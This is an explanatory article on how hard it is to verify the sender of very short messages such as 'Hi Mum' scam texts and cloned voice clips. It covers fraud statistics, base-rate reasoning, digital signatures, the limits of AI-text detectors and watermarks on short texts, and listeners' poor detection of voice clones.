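# How to verify who sent a very short message when AI can imitate anyone

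## What has to be checked when a short message arrives

Verifying the origin of a message means establishing which person sent it, rather than which tool wrote it or which account it came from. This is hardest with short messages, such as a text of up to about 50 words, a voice clip of up to about 15 seconds, or a single image. In a common example, a parent receives a text from an unfamiliar number that reads, "Mum, new number, can you pay this today?" If the parent replies, the sender says that their phone is lost and their bank account is locked, and eventually asks for a transfer or help with the rent, according to The Independent.

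A message of eight words gives the reader little to examine. Agarwal, Suarez-Tangil and Vasek (2025) point out in *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* that, besides its text, an ordinary text message (SMS) carries only a timestamp and the sender's number or name.

### Four separate questions

A parent who wonders whether the text is real is asking several things at once:

- Machine authorship: did a person or an AI system compose the words, the voice or the picture?
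- Account or key: which phone number, account or cryptographic key sent the message?
- Control: which person was using that number, account or key at the time?
- Honesty: is the request truthful, and will the money go where the sender says?

AI detectors address whether a machine wrote a message, which does not establish whether the message is genuine. A daughter who really has broken her phone may dictate a few words to an AI assistant and let it tidy them up, making her genuine message machine-written. A fraudster can type eight words without help. Criminals wrote short scam texts long before language models could do it for them. *Detection and Prevention of Smishing Attacks* (2025) analysed 362 scam texts, most of them from a public collection more than a decade old, and found an average length of about 25 words, compared with about 15 for the 4,807 legitimate texts.

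News reports in August 2026 said that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had exchanged messages with someone posing as Susie Wiles, the US president's chief of staff. Burnham became suspicious and broke off contact, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *British leader reportedly exchanged messages with impostor of top White House official* (2026), and the White House said the incident had nothing to do with a hack of Wiles's devices. The story does not attribute the messages to AI, but Burnham needed to know whether Wiles had sent them in either case.

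Confirming the account also doesn't establish who is using it or whether the message is true. A thief can send messages from a stolen phone, and the phone's owner can pass on a lie that he believes.

### Five attacks

The text to "Mum" is a new-number attack. The criminal buys a SIM card, writes as a son or daughter, and explains the unfamiliar number with a lost or broken phone. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, lists this among the common message scams, and its Christmas warning for 2026 featured a child whose phone broke on a night out, according to Love Ballymena's *Five Christmas scams to watch out for* (2026). The best data on the attack come from Agarwal and colleagues, who studied four months of reports to 7726, the number to which British mobile users forward suspicious texts. They found 6,794 distinct "Hi Mum" or "Hi Dad" texts. About 97 per cent contained no link, so a filter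 that looks for malicious web addresses would have missed them. More than 99 per cent of the senders' numbers were British, which the researchers attribute partly to how easy it is to buy a prepaid SIM in the UK without proof of identity. Half of the numbers were still working four weeks after the scam text. The criminal really does hold the number, and only the claim to be a son or daughter is false.

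In a spoofed-number attack, the criminal makes a call or text appear to come from someone else's number. If the recipient has saved that number, the phone may display the contact's name. Ofcom requires phone companies to block calls from abroad that falsely show a UK landline number, but it says some may get through.

In an account takeover, the message comes from the real account, often underneath years of genuine conversation. A criminal can do this through a SIM swap, persuading a mobile company to move the victim's phone service to the criminal's own device. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles reports from the public to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists 971 complaints of SIM swapping and losses of $17.4 million. A criminal can also talk the owner into reading out a login code. In either case, checking the number or account confirms that it is genuine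 but doesn't reveal that somebody else is using it.

AI software can clone a particular person's voice from samples, which may come from online videos. Jennifer DeStefano told a US Senate subcommittee about callers who claimed to have kidnapped her 15-year-old daughter and demanded a ransom. She believed she was hearing her daughter until she learned that the girl was safe on a ski trip, as Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* recounts. Criminals can combine voice cloning with any of the other attacks. The bank Santander says voice imitation is already making the "Hi Mum" scam more realistic, according to The Independent's *WhatsApp warning over new 'Hi Mum' message scam*.

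In the remaining attack, the real person writes the message, but under pressure or because someone has deceived them. In cryptocurrency investment fraud, for example, criminals show the victim fake profits on a fake platform and then, as the FBI describes, demand "taxes" and fees when the victim tries to withdraw. A victim who then texts his sister for a loan is using his own phone and his own words, and he sincerely expects to repay her. Every identity check will succeed, but the sister's money will still go to the criminals.

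| Attack | Number or account | Person in control | Made by a machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New number | Real, but unknown to the recipient | Criminal | Possibly |
| Spoofed number | Differs from the one on the screen | Criminal | Possibly |
| Account takeover | The genuine one | Criminal | Possibly |
| Cloned voice | Any | Criminal | Yes |
| Real person under pressure or deception | The genuine one | The real person | Possibly |

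### The size of the problem

The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints of internet crime in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. It marked 22,364 of them as "AI Related", and these accounted for $893 million of the losses. Most of that money was lost to investment fraud. "Distress" scams, in which a cloned voice imitates a loved one in trouble, accounted for just over $5 million.

| FBI crime type, 2025 | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | All losses |
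|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $8,649 million |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | $3,047 million |
| Confidence and romance (includes distress scams) | 626 | $19.0 million | $929 million |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | $798 million |
| All complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million | $20,877 million |

These categories do not fit this subject well. The AI label means only that the "information reported contains a reference to artificial intelligence", so the count can include a victim who wrongly suspects a cloned voice but leaves out one who never notices the cloning. The label was also new in 2025, at least in the figures for victims over 60, for which the FBI gives no earlier numbers. The breakdown by crime type is incomplete, since its entries add up to about 13,500 complaints and leave about 8,900 AI-related complaints without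 a type.

The FBI thinks that AI's role in scams is under-counted. It notes that investment scams as a whole cost over $8 billion and infers that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. That may well be so, but the gap between this total and the losses attributed to AI is weak evidence for it, since plenty of investment fraud needs no AI.

The report has no separate category for short messages. Its "Phishing/Spoofing" category covers texts, emails and calls supposedly from a legitimate company, so the text to "Mum" belongs under confidence fraud, along with romances that criminals keep up for months. The "account takeover" figures, about 4,700 complaints and $359.7 million, cover criminals who pose as a bank's support staff, not hijacked messaging accounts. The report also doesn't count real people who pass on a fraudulent request in good faith.

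Many victims never complain to the FBI. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates true losses in 2025 at $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both estimates are about seven times the FBI's figures, which suggests that the group applied a single multiplier to all losses. If so, the AI estimate provides no new evidence of how often victims of AI fraud fail to report it.

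Britain has a similar gap between exposure and recorded loss. About 35 per cent of UK consumers have received a "Hi Mum" or "Hi Dad" message, according to research quoted by Virgin Money. Yet victims reported losses of only £226,744 to Action Fraud, then the national reporting centre, between 2023 and 2025, according to The Independent, and this total is best treated as a minimum. Agarwal and colleagues cite a figure of more than £162 million for British losses in 2024 alone to fraud that began with a call or text and ended with the victim making the transfer, but that figure also includes many other kinds of scam.

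### Base rates and likelihood ratios

How far a warning from any test can be trusted depends on the base rate, which is the share of fraudulent messages among all those tested. None of the figures above measures it. For instance, Agarwal and colleagues classed 40 per cent of the distinct texts in their data as scams, but these all came from messages that users had already picked out and reported.

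In an invented example, 1 in 100 messages of some kind is fraudulent, and a test flags 90 per cent of the fraudulent ones (its true-positive rate) and 5 per cent of the genuine ones (its false-positive rate). Among 10,000 messages, the test flags 90 of the 100 fraudulent ones and 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones. Only 90 of the 585 warnings, or about 15 per cent, are correct.

Odds give the same answer faster. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more often a result occurs with fakes than with genuine items, here 90 divided by 5, or 18. The rule is:

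posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds of fraud are 1 to 99. Multiplied by 18, they become 18 to 99, which is again a probability of about 15 per cent. Other kinds of message, such as urgent requests for money from unknown numbers, might be fraudulent half the time. The prior odds are then 1 to 1, the posterior odds are 18 to 1, and the same warning is right about 95 per cent of the time. The circumstances of a message can therefore matter as much as the quality of the test.

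The calculation so far assumes a test for fraud, but an AI detector tests whether a machine wrote the message, which is much weaker evidence. Suppose that AI writes 60 per cent of fraudulent texts and 30 per cent of genuine ones. Even a flawless detector would then be only twice as likely to flag a fraudulent text as a genuine one. This likelihood ratio of 2 raises the odds of fraud from 1:99 to 2:99, a probability of about 2 per cent. With the error rates of the earlier example, the ratio falls to about 1.8. A better detector could not raise it above 2, because the limit depends on how often fraudsters and honest senders use AI. If both groups used it equally often, the ratio would be 1 and the result would provide no information about fraud.

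### How a digital signature works

A digital signature avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on how the message reads. The sender's software creates two linked numbers, a secret key that stays on the sender's device and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a message, the software reduces it to a fixed-length fingerprint, known as a hash, and combines the hash with the secret key to produce a short code. This code is the signature, which is sent with the message. The recipient's software uses the public key to check that the signature matches the message. The check fails if anyone has changed even a comma, and the method is designed so that nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce a signature that passes. It works as well on eight words as on a whole book. However, a signature identifies only a key, so the recipient still needs a trustworthy way to learn whose key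 it is. A criminal can create his own key pair and use it to put a valid signature on "Mum, new number".

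## Testing a short text for machine authorship

Most text messages carry no digital signature, so a parent who receives "Mum, new number, can you pay this today?" has little to examine except the words. Several companies sell software that estimates from the wording alone whether AI wrote a message. It is hard to get a correct result from a text this short, and even a correct result would be little help in detecting fraud, because honest people use AI too.

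Software can look for two kinds of evidence. AI detectors rely on language models' unintended habits of wording. Watermark tests use the model maker's secret key to look for a hidden pattern that the maker added deliberately. Either way, each token provides only a little evidence, and a short text has few tokens.

### How a detector scores a text

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and picks one, usually from the more probable tokens. To test a finished text, a detector runs a language model over it and records how probable each token was, given the tokens before it. Machine-written text tends to contain more high-probability tokens than text written by people.

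The detector turns the probability a language model gives each token into a number, averages these numbers, and flags the text if the average is above a threshold. The simplest method, log-likelihood, averages the logarithms of the probabilities. Log-rank uses each token's position in the model's list of candidates, ordered from most to least probable. Binoculars compares how improbable the text is under two related language models.

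An average over a few tokens is unreliable for the same reason as an opinion poll of a few people. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, work out how unreliable it is. They write the score of a text of n tokens as

s = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ) / n

where φ₁ is the number for the first token, and so on. In human text these numbers have a mean of μ0 and a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of σ0. In machine text the mean is μ1, which is higher, and the standard deviation is σ1. If tokens were independent of each other, the standard deviation of the average would be σ0/√n. In real sentences one word helps to predict the next, so n tokens are worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, ρn, where ρ lies between 0 and 1. The standard deviation of the score is then σ0/√(ρn).

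The text to "Mum" has eight words, or about 11 tokens. Scores for 10-token texts are spread about 4.5 (√20) times as widely as scores for 200-token texts. If the gap between the average human and machine scores stays the same, the two groups overlap far more.

A detector might do better by averaging only the most informative tokens in a text. Han, Xu and Cai (2026), in *When Less is More*, tried discarding the tokens that a language model could most easily predict. They measured the results by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen machine text looks more machine-like to the detector than a randomly chosen human text, where 0.5 is chance. Discarding half of the tokens raised the average AUROC from 0.85 to 0.93 on text from older and weaker models, but lowered AUROC from 0.88 to 0.84 on text from GPT-4o and from 0.82 to 0.79 on text from GPT-4-Turbo. The predictable tokens of stronger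 models don't particularly hurt detection, and removing them makes the average noisier.

### Why a threshold from long texts fails on short ones

Developers usually tune detectors on passages of several hundred tokens. Suppose that a developer picks the threshold τ so that a share α of human texts with n0 tokens score above it. If the scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the threshold is

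τ = μ0 + z·σ0/√(ρn0)

where z depends only on α. For a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, z is 2.326, because 1 per cent of a normal distribution lies more than 2.326 standard deviations above the mean.

Now the detector receives human texts of a different length, n. Their scores still centre on μ0, but the standard deviation is σ0/√(ρn). The distance from the mean to the threshold, counted in these new standard deviations, is

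(τ − μ0) / (σ0/√(ρn)) = z·√(n/n0)

Both σ0 and ρ cancel out. If Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x, the false-positive rate at length n is

FPR(n) = 1 − Φ(z·√(n/n0))

A detector with a threshold that wrongly flags 1 per cent of 200-token human texts would wrongly flag about 30 per cent of 10-token ones. The threshold is 2.326 standard deviations above the mean for 200-token texts. For 10-token texts, √(n/n0) is √(10/200), or 0.224, so the same threshold is only 2.326 × 0.224 = 0.52 standard deviations above the mean. About 30 per cent of a normal distribution lies above that point.

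Janga and Zhan checked the formula on simulated scores, in which the average machine token scored a quarter of a standard deviation higher than the average human token. They also tried the obvious fix of choosing a new threshold for each length.

| Tokens | False positives with the 200-token threshold, by formula | The same, in simulation | Machine texts caught with a separate 1% threshold for each length |
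|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.1% | 29.5% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 23.1% | 22.6% | 6.8% |
| 30 | 18.4% | 18.2% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 12.2% | 12.3% | 14.8% |
| 100 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 31.2% |
| 200 | 1.0% | 1.1% | about 60% |

Setting a separate threshold for each text length holds the false-positive rate at 1 per cent. But at 10 tokens the threshold has to be so high that the test misses 96 per cent of machine texts.

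### How much text a detector needs

The same reasoning gives the shortest text on which a detector can reach a chosen performance. The threshold for a false-positive rate α at length n is μ0 + z·σ0/√(ρn). Machine texts of that length have scores that centre on μ1 with a standard deviation of σ1/√(ρn). To catch 80 per cent of them, the threshold must lie 0.842 of these standard deviations below μ1. In general, if z′ is the number that corresponds to the desired true-positive rate,

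μ0 + z·σ0/√(ρn) = μ1 − z′·σ1/√(ρn)

Solving for n gives the minimum length:

n* = (1/ρ) × ((z·σ0 + z′·σ1) / (μ1 − μ0))²

In the simulation, σ0 and σ1 are both 1, the difference between the means is 0.25, and ρ is 0.54. With z = 2.326 for 1 per cent false positives and z′ = 0.842 for 80 per cent true positives, the fraction is 3.168/0.25, or 12.67. Its square is about 160.6, and dividing by ρ gives 298 tokens, or roughly 220 words. The shortest length at which the simulated detector reached 80 per cent true positives was 300 tokens.

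The amount of text a detector needs is inversely proportional to the square of the separation between the means, so a detector with twice the separation needs a quarter of the text. To perform as well with 10 tokens as the simulated detector does with 298, a detector would need about five and a half times the separation. Choosing a better threshold cannot make up for that difference.

### Results from real detectors

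Janga and Zhan then tested log-likelihood, log-rank and Binoculars on real writing. The human passages came from Wikipedia, news articles and Amazon reviews, all written before AI chatbots were publicly available. The machine passages came from two small models that anyone can download, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The researchers cut each passage down to its first 10, 20, 30, 50, 100 or 200 tokens. They used a separate set of human passages to choose a threshold for each length, aiming for a false-positive rate of 5 per cent.

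| Tokens | Caught by log-likelihood | Caught by log-rank | Caught by Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7% | 2.9% | 10.5% |
| 20 | 5.1% | 4.6% | 13.0% |
| 30 | 9.7% | 7.4% | 15.7% |
| 50 | 9.7% | 9.4% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 21.1% | 29.3% |
| 200 | 36.3% | 37.0% | 59.1% |

A detector that flagged 5 per cent of all texts at random would catch 5 per cent of the machine-written ones. On texts of 10 tokens, the log-likelihood and log-rank tests do no better, and Binoculars catches about 10 per cent.

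When the researchers instead applied the 200-token threshold to every length, the detectors erred in opposite directions. Binoculars flagged 29.4 per cent of human texts at 10 tokens and 16.7 per cent at 50. Its average score for human text hardly changes with length, as the formula for FPR(n) assumes. For a nominal 5 per cent, the formula predicts 36 per cent at 10 tokens. The measured rate is lower because the scores spread out less in shorter texts than the formula assumes. Log-likelihood flagged only 1.0 per cent of human texts at 10 tokens. The first words of any text are hard to predict because so little comes before them, so short texts look less machine-like whoever wrote them. The mean human score was −5.48 at 10 tokens and −3.46 at 200. A log-likelihood detector with a long-text threshold therefore rarely flags short human texts, but it also misses nearly all short machine-written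 ones.

Binoculars provides little information about a very short text, even with a threshold suited to the text's length. If machines wrote 100 of 1,000 incoming texts, each 10 tokens long, Binoculars would flag about 10 or 11 of the machine texts and 45 of the 900 human ones. A flag would therefore raise the probability of machine authorship from 10 to about 19 per cent, and the absence of a flag would lower it only to about 9.5 per cent. At 200 tokens, a flag would raise the probability to about 57 per cent.

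The flag is even weaker evidence of fraud than of machine authorship. If AI writes 60 per cent of fraudulent texts and 30 per cent of genuine ones, as in the earlier invented example, a Binoculars flag on a 10-token text has a likelihood ratio of about 1.25. It would raise a 1 per cent chance of fraud to about 1.2 per cent.

Janga and Zhan propose that a detector should decline to answer when it catches too few machine texts of the relevant length. When they required detectors to catch 80 per cent, their rule returned "insufficient evidence" for all three detectors at every length up to 200 tokens. At 50 per cent, only Binoculars passed, and only at 200 tokens. By their formula, log-likelihood would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80 per cent. This estimate is rough because the formula assumes that the means and spreads of the scores do not change with length, and for log-likelihood they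 do.

These figures may not hold for text messages. The short passages were the openings of longer ones, whereas a text message is usually complete. The data also contained no private messages, and results varied widely with the kind of writing. At 50 tokens, a single log-likelihood threshold flagged 13.2 per cent of the human passages from Wikipedia but 0.8 per cent from news articles. A threshold that suits either could be badly wrong for a teenager's texts.

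Gehring and Paaßen (2025), in *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education*, found the same effect of length with other detectors. They cut student essays of about 300 words to 250, 200, 150, 100 and 50 words, and all four detectors got worse as the essays shrank. A classifier based on the language model RoBERTa held up best, but its performance on the shortest texts was still very limited.

The study also tested human essays that AI had lightly corrected. With false positives held at 5 per cent, RoBERTa caught 99.8 per cent of fully AI-written essays when the human essays were untouched, but only 51.8 per cent when the human essays had been corrected. These were full-length essays, so a daughter who lets her phone polish a text would be a problem for a detector even if she wrote at length.

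### Commercial detectors

The best commercial detectors do much better than this. Pangram, for example, is a neural network trained on many human and machine texts. It can respond to how words combine rather than only averaging one number per token, so the minimum-length formula does not apply to it directly.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on imitations of them by four AI models. On long passages, Pangram almost never mistook human text for AI text or the reverse. A separate test used passages of under 50 words, 160 by humans and 160 from each AI model. Originality.ai did not score some of these because they were too short, so Jabarian and Imas left it out of that test.

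| Passages under 50 words | Pangram: human texts flagged | Pangram: AI texts missed, by model | GPTZero: human texts flagged | GPTZero: AI texts missed, by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 1.9% | 0–1.5% | 3.0% | 1.5–13.4% |
| Blogs | 0% | 0–3.4% | 1.7% | 0–13.8% |
| News | 0% | 0–22.2% | 0% | 0–44.4% |
| Restaurant reviews | 2.5% | 0–6.7% | 3.3% | 6.7–20.0% |

Pangram's results on Amazon reviews imply a likelihood ratio of about 50. If one text in ten were machine-written, a flag from Pangram would raise the probability that a text is machine-written to about 85 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for a flag from Binoculars at 10 tokens. This is good evidence that detectors can work on texts of a few dozen words. The news results are weaker evidence because the error rates are all multiples of one ninth, which suggests that there were only nine news passages per model.

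The study does not show how performance changes below 50 words, although a 45-word review gives a detector more than five times as much to analyse as an eight-word text. In their main tests, Jabarian and Imas also set the thresholds on the same passages they used to measure errors, to show each detector at its best. Ordinary use is therefore likely to produce more mistakes. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPTZero's own evaluation found its highest false-positive rate on short documents.

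Pangram requires at least 50 words to check a text, according to *Why does Pangram have a minimum word count?* by Masrour (2025), an engineer at the company. He gives the example of "delve", which appeared nearly 15 times as often in AI writing as in human writing in Pangram's data. People also write "delve", so the detector has to analyze how the word is used in the surrounding text. He quotes two fragments, "a chance to delve into the" and "opportunity to delve into this", one from ChatGPT and one from himself, and asks whether the reader could tell them apart. The scam texts in the smishing study averaged about 25 words, about half of Pangram's minimum.

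No detector can determine whether a person or an AI model wrote a short message that both would word identically, such as "Can you call me?" Long texts don't have this problem because a person and a model are very unlikely to make hundreds of the same choices.

Criminals can also ask a model to imitate somebody's style. In 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI tested detectors on such imitations, using passages of about 500 words. It gave three AI models five real passages by each of 99 authors and asked them to write a new one in the same style. It also asked the models to write on the same topics from a plain prompt of a few words. Each of three detectors then received 297 imitations, 297 passages written from plain prompts and 495 human passages.

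| Detector | Human texts flagged | Plain AI texts missed | Style imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | under 1% | 18% |

Pangram failed to flag 25 per cent of the imitations of scientists, but only 1 per cent of the imitations of fiction writers. It missed 10 per cent overall, or 6 per cent without the verdicts of "mixed" authorship that Epoch AI counted as misses. A criminal who has taken over a messaging account has years of the owner's messages to use as examples. It is unknown whether imitation works equally well in a text of a dozen words, but imitation is unlikely to make detection easier.

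### Text watermarks

A watermark does not depend on any difference between human and machine style. The best-known design is the green list from *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues. Before the model picks each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary at random into a green part, with a share γ of all tokens, and a red part. It then makes the green tokens slightly more probable. The division changes from token to token, so readers do not notice the watermark.

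Anyone with the key can repeat the divisions and count the green tokens. A person who knows nothing of the key will land on green about γn times in a text of n tokens, with a standard deviation of √(nγ(1−γ)). If the actual number of green tokens is g, the test result is

z = (g − γn) / √(nγ(1−γ))

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds the count expected by chance. If the scores for human texts follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 4 wrongly flags about one in 32,000 of them.

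If γ = 0.5 and every token in a text is green, g equals n and the formula reduces to z = √n, so the text needs at least 16 tokens to reach z = 4. If 70 per cent of the tokens are green, z = 0.4√n and it needs 100 tokens.

| Share of tokens that are green | Tokens needed for z = 4 | Approximate words |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 | 12 |
| 90% | 25 | 19 |
| 80% | 45 | 34 |
| 70% | 100 | 75 |
| 60% | 400 | 300 |

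The text to "Mum" has about 11 tokens, so even if every one is green it scores only √11, or about 3.3, which is below the threshold. Detecting a real watermark also takes more text than the table suggests. If each token has a 70 per cent chance of being green, about half of all 100-token texts will contain fewer than 70 green tokens by chance and fail the test. Janga and Zhan point out that the minimum-length formula applies here too. If the tokens are independent, it gives about 142 tokens, or a little over 100 words, for catching 80 per cent of such watermarked texts.

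A lower threshold would make it possible to test shorter texts, but it would also cause more false alarms. Dao and colleagues argue that many watermark tests already produce more false alarms than their designers state. The stated rate is often an average over all the secret keys a company might have chosen, but the company uses one key for everything. Some keys happen to place common word pairs on the green list, and tests that use them flag human writing too often.

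The researchers tried 1,000 keys for each of several watermarks. In their reconstruction of textGrain, OpenAI's text watermark, the false-positive rate averaged the promised 1 per cent, but on the worst collection of texts 4.5 per cent of the keys had rates above 1.5 per cent. They also tested Google's published detector for its SynthID-Text watermark. With the threshold set for a 1 per cent false-positive rate on ordinary web pages, it wrongly flagged over a third of human-written Python code. The companies' own detectors are not public and may behave differently. Text messages also differ from web pages, so a threshold set on web pages may fail for them too.

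To keep the false-positive rate below 1 per cent for almost any key, Dao and colleagues recommend running tests at a nominal rate of 0.0025 per cent. If the average rate over all keys is no higher than that, at most 0.5 per cent of keys can have a rate above 0.5 per cent, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 0.0025 per cent. The stricter threshold reduces detection only slightly on passages of 1,000 tokens, but progressively more on shorter ones. For a green list with γ = 0.5, a human text of n tokens has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of being entirely green. This chance falls below 0.0025 per cent only at 16 tokens or more, so the test cannot flag a shorter text, however strong the watermark.

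SynthID-Text, the method behind the marks in Gemini and Claude, works somewhat differently. The model draws several candidates for the next token, and the key and the preceding tokens give each candidate a score. The candidates then meet in a knockout tournament in which the higher score wins. The detector recalculates the scores of the chosen tokens and looks for an average that is too high to be chance. Length matters in the same way as for a green list. *TextSeal* (2026) uses the test

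z = (S − Nμ0) / (σ0√N)

where S is the sum of the scores, N is their number, and μ0 and σ0 are the mean and standard deviation that each score would have without a watermark.

Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two small models. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, it detected 39 per cent of watermarked passages at 200 tokens and between 56 and 59 per cent at 400. They used the simplest detector, and the companies may do better with their own settings.

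OpenAI's figures for textGrain are higher. It detects about 80 per cent of 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1 per cent, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. If the watermark in each token were equally strong in shorter texts, the formulas above would give a detection rate of about 5 per cent for 10 tokens, but this is an extrapolation, and the normal distribution is a poor guide to texts that short. Editing also reduces detection, to 17 per cent once a quarter of the words have changed, which means two words in an eight-word text.

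### Why predictable phrases leave no room for a mark

All of these watermarks rely on uncertainty about which token the model will produce next. Entropy measures that uncertainty. If two candidates are equally probable, the entropy is one bit, and the key can determine which one is used without harming the text. If one candidate has a probability of 99 per cent, the entropy is about 0.08 bits, and the key has almost no influence on the choice.

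Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work. After "Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica", so that word cannot carry the watermark. Similarly, when Claude corrects someone's grammar, only the few words it changes can carry the watermark.

The effect can be large for computer code. In tests by Nemecek and colleagues, between 25 and 31 per cent of the short programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. Detection on code had an AUROC of 0.55 for one model and 0.57 for the other, barely better than chance.

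Many scam texts also leave a model little choice of wording. If a criminal asks for a text in which a daughter says she has a new number and needs a bill paid today, the model can vary the greeting and a few connecting words. If he dictates the exact text and asks only for correct spelling, the model may have nothing to vary.

Researchers have tried to design watermarks for predictable text. In *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) use ideas from coding theory, the mathematics of sending information reliably, to get more signal from each small choice. They report high detection accuracy with little loss of quality, particularly on predictable text. In *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) study watermarks that provably leave a model's output looking unchanged to anyone without the key. Earlier schemes of this kind required many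 tokens with high entropy, in an amount that grew with the size of the vocabulary. They show that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, a fixed amount of entropy per token can be enough. These methods make better use of the few choices a model has, but they cannot mark a word for which it had no alternative, and a message of eleven tokens contains at most eleven choices.

### Which text carries a watermark

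Until recently, few AI systems marked their text. Google has used SynthID-Text to mark text in its Gemini products since 2024. According to Nemecek and colleagues, the EU AI Act's rules on marking AI-generated content took effect on 2 August 2026, and by then about 190 organisations had signed a voluntary code on how to follow them.

Anthropic marks text from Claude worldwide. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists all models from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Fable 5.2 as supported, along with several older ones. On the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks words.

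OpenAI is more selective. In October 2026 it announced a watermark for text and code generated in the EU (Bonk, *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*, 2026). Developers elsewhere who build on OpenAI's models can switch it on. Under this plan, a "Hi Mum" text that a criminal in Britain writes with ChatGPT would normally carry no watermark.

A criminal can also run an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on his own computer. Green lists and SynthID-Text are part of the software that picks the tokens, so he can leave them out. Some newer designs put the watermark into the model's internal numbers instead, which makes it harder to remove. But he can still choose an unmarked model or type the message himself.

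A recipient can learn almost nothing from the absence of a watermark. A detected watermark is stronger evidence that AI was involved, but according to Anthropic, the mark is the same whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited someone else's.

Recipients cannot easily run the test. Anthropic's detector is in a private preview for organisations such as regulators, police forces, news media and researchers, and OpenAI is also giving researchers access first. Each company has its own key, so a full check would mean submitting the text to every company's detector. Anthropic also warns that a very short passage may contain too little text for a reliable signal, and OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

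## Testing a few seconds of speech

"Mum, new number, can you pay this today?" takes two or three seconds to say. A recording captures pitch, rhythm and accent as well as the eight words, and a parent has years of experience of how a daughter sounds. Two seconds of sound also give software thousands of measurements, compared with about 11 tokens for the text. Detectors can make good use of this extra information, at least in the laboratory, but human listeners make surprisingly little use of it.

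### Hearing whether a voice is synthetic

In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people in the United States the openings of 16 scam calls, each 10 to 15 seconds long. The calls used four scripts, about bank fraud, tax fraud, a lottery and a prize. Each script had a calm version and an urgent one, each spoken once by a man and once by a synthetic voice from the company Play.ht. The listeners labelled each clip as human, AI or unsure. On average, they labelled 37.5 per cent of the clips correctly.

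The researchers counted every "unsure" as a mistake, so a score below 50 per cent doesn't mean that the listeners did worse than chance. A better measure is discriminability, which compares how often people answer "AI" for synthetic voices with how often they do so for real ones. It was close to zero. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight synthetic clips and "AI" for five of the eight human ones. The nine listeners who had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programmes got 9.6 clips wrong on average, against 10 for the whole group.

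Many listeners took an "um", a pause or a stumble as proof that the speaker was human, but the researchers had written the same hesitations into the scripts for both the human and AI voices. Listeners also associated flat delivery with machines, so they mistook some of the more monotonous human recordings for AI.

The study used only two men and two synthetic voices, so one unusual speaker could have changed the result. The synthetic voices were also generic rather than clones of real people's voices. The experiment therefore tested whether a stranger sounds artificial, which is a different task from telling a daughter's voice from a clone of it.

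Two larger studies included clones of real people, made with software from ElevenLabs. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned 220 speakers and asked 300 listeners to judge clips that lasted about five seconds on average. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) used single sentences and groups of 50 listeners, testing clones and generic synthetic voices separately, then mixing both with the human recordings. Each likelihood ratio in the table is calculated from the two percentages beside it.

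| Test | Synthetic voices judged AI | Real voices judged AI | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 61% | 33% | 1.9 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones only | 42% | 38% | 1.1 |
| Lavan and colleagues, generic voices only | 59% | 19% | 3.1 |
| Lavan and colleagues, mixed test: clones | 30% | 28% | 1.1 |
| Lavan and colleagues, mixed test: generic voices | 61% | 28% | 2.2 |

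A ratio of 1.1 means a listener's suspicion is almost worthless as evidence. The clones in Lavan and colleagues' tests were harder to spot than the generic voices, so Bhatti and colleagues probably did not test the hardest case. The clones also made people doubt real speakers. Listeners judged 81 per cent of the human recordings to be human when the other voices were generic, but only 62 per cent of the same recordings when the other voices were clones.

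Lavan and colleagues removed breaths and background noise from all their clips and avoided recordings with reading mistakes, which may have made the task harder than with raw audio. Barrington and colleagues kept such sounds, and their listeners often mentioned background noise as a clue, but it had no significant effect on their accuracy.

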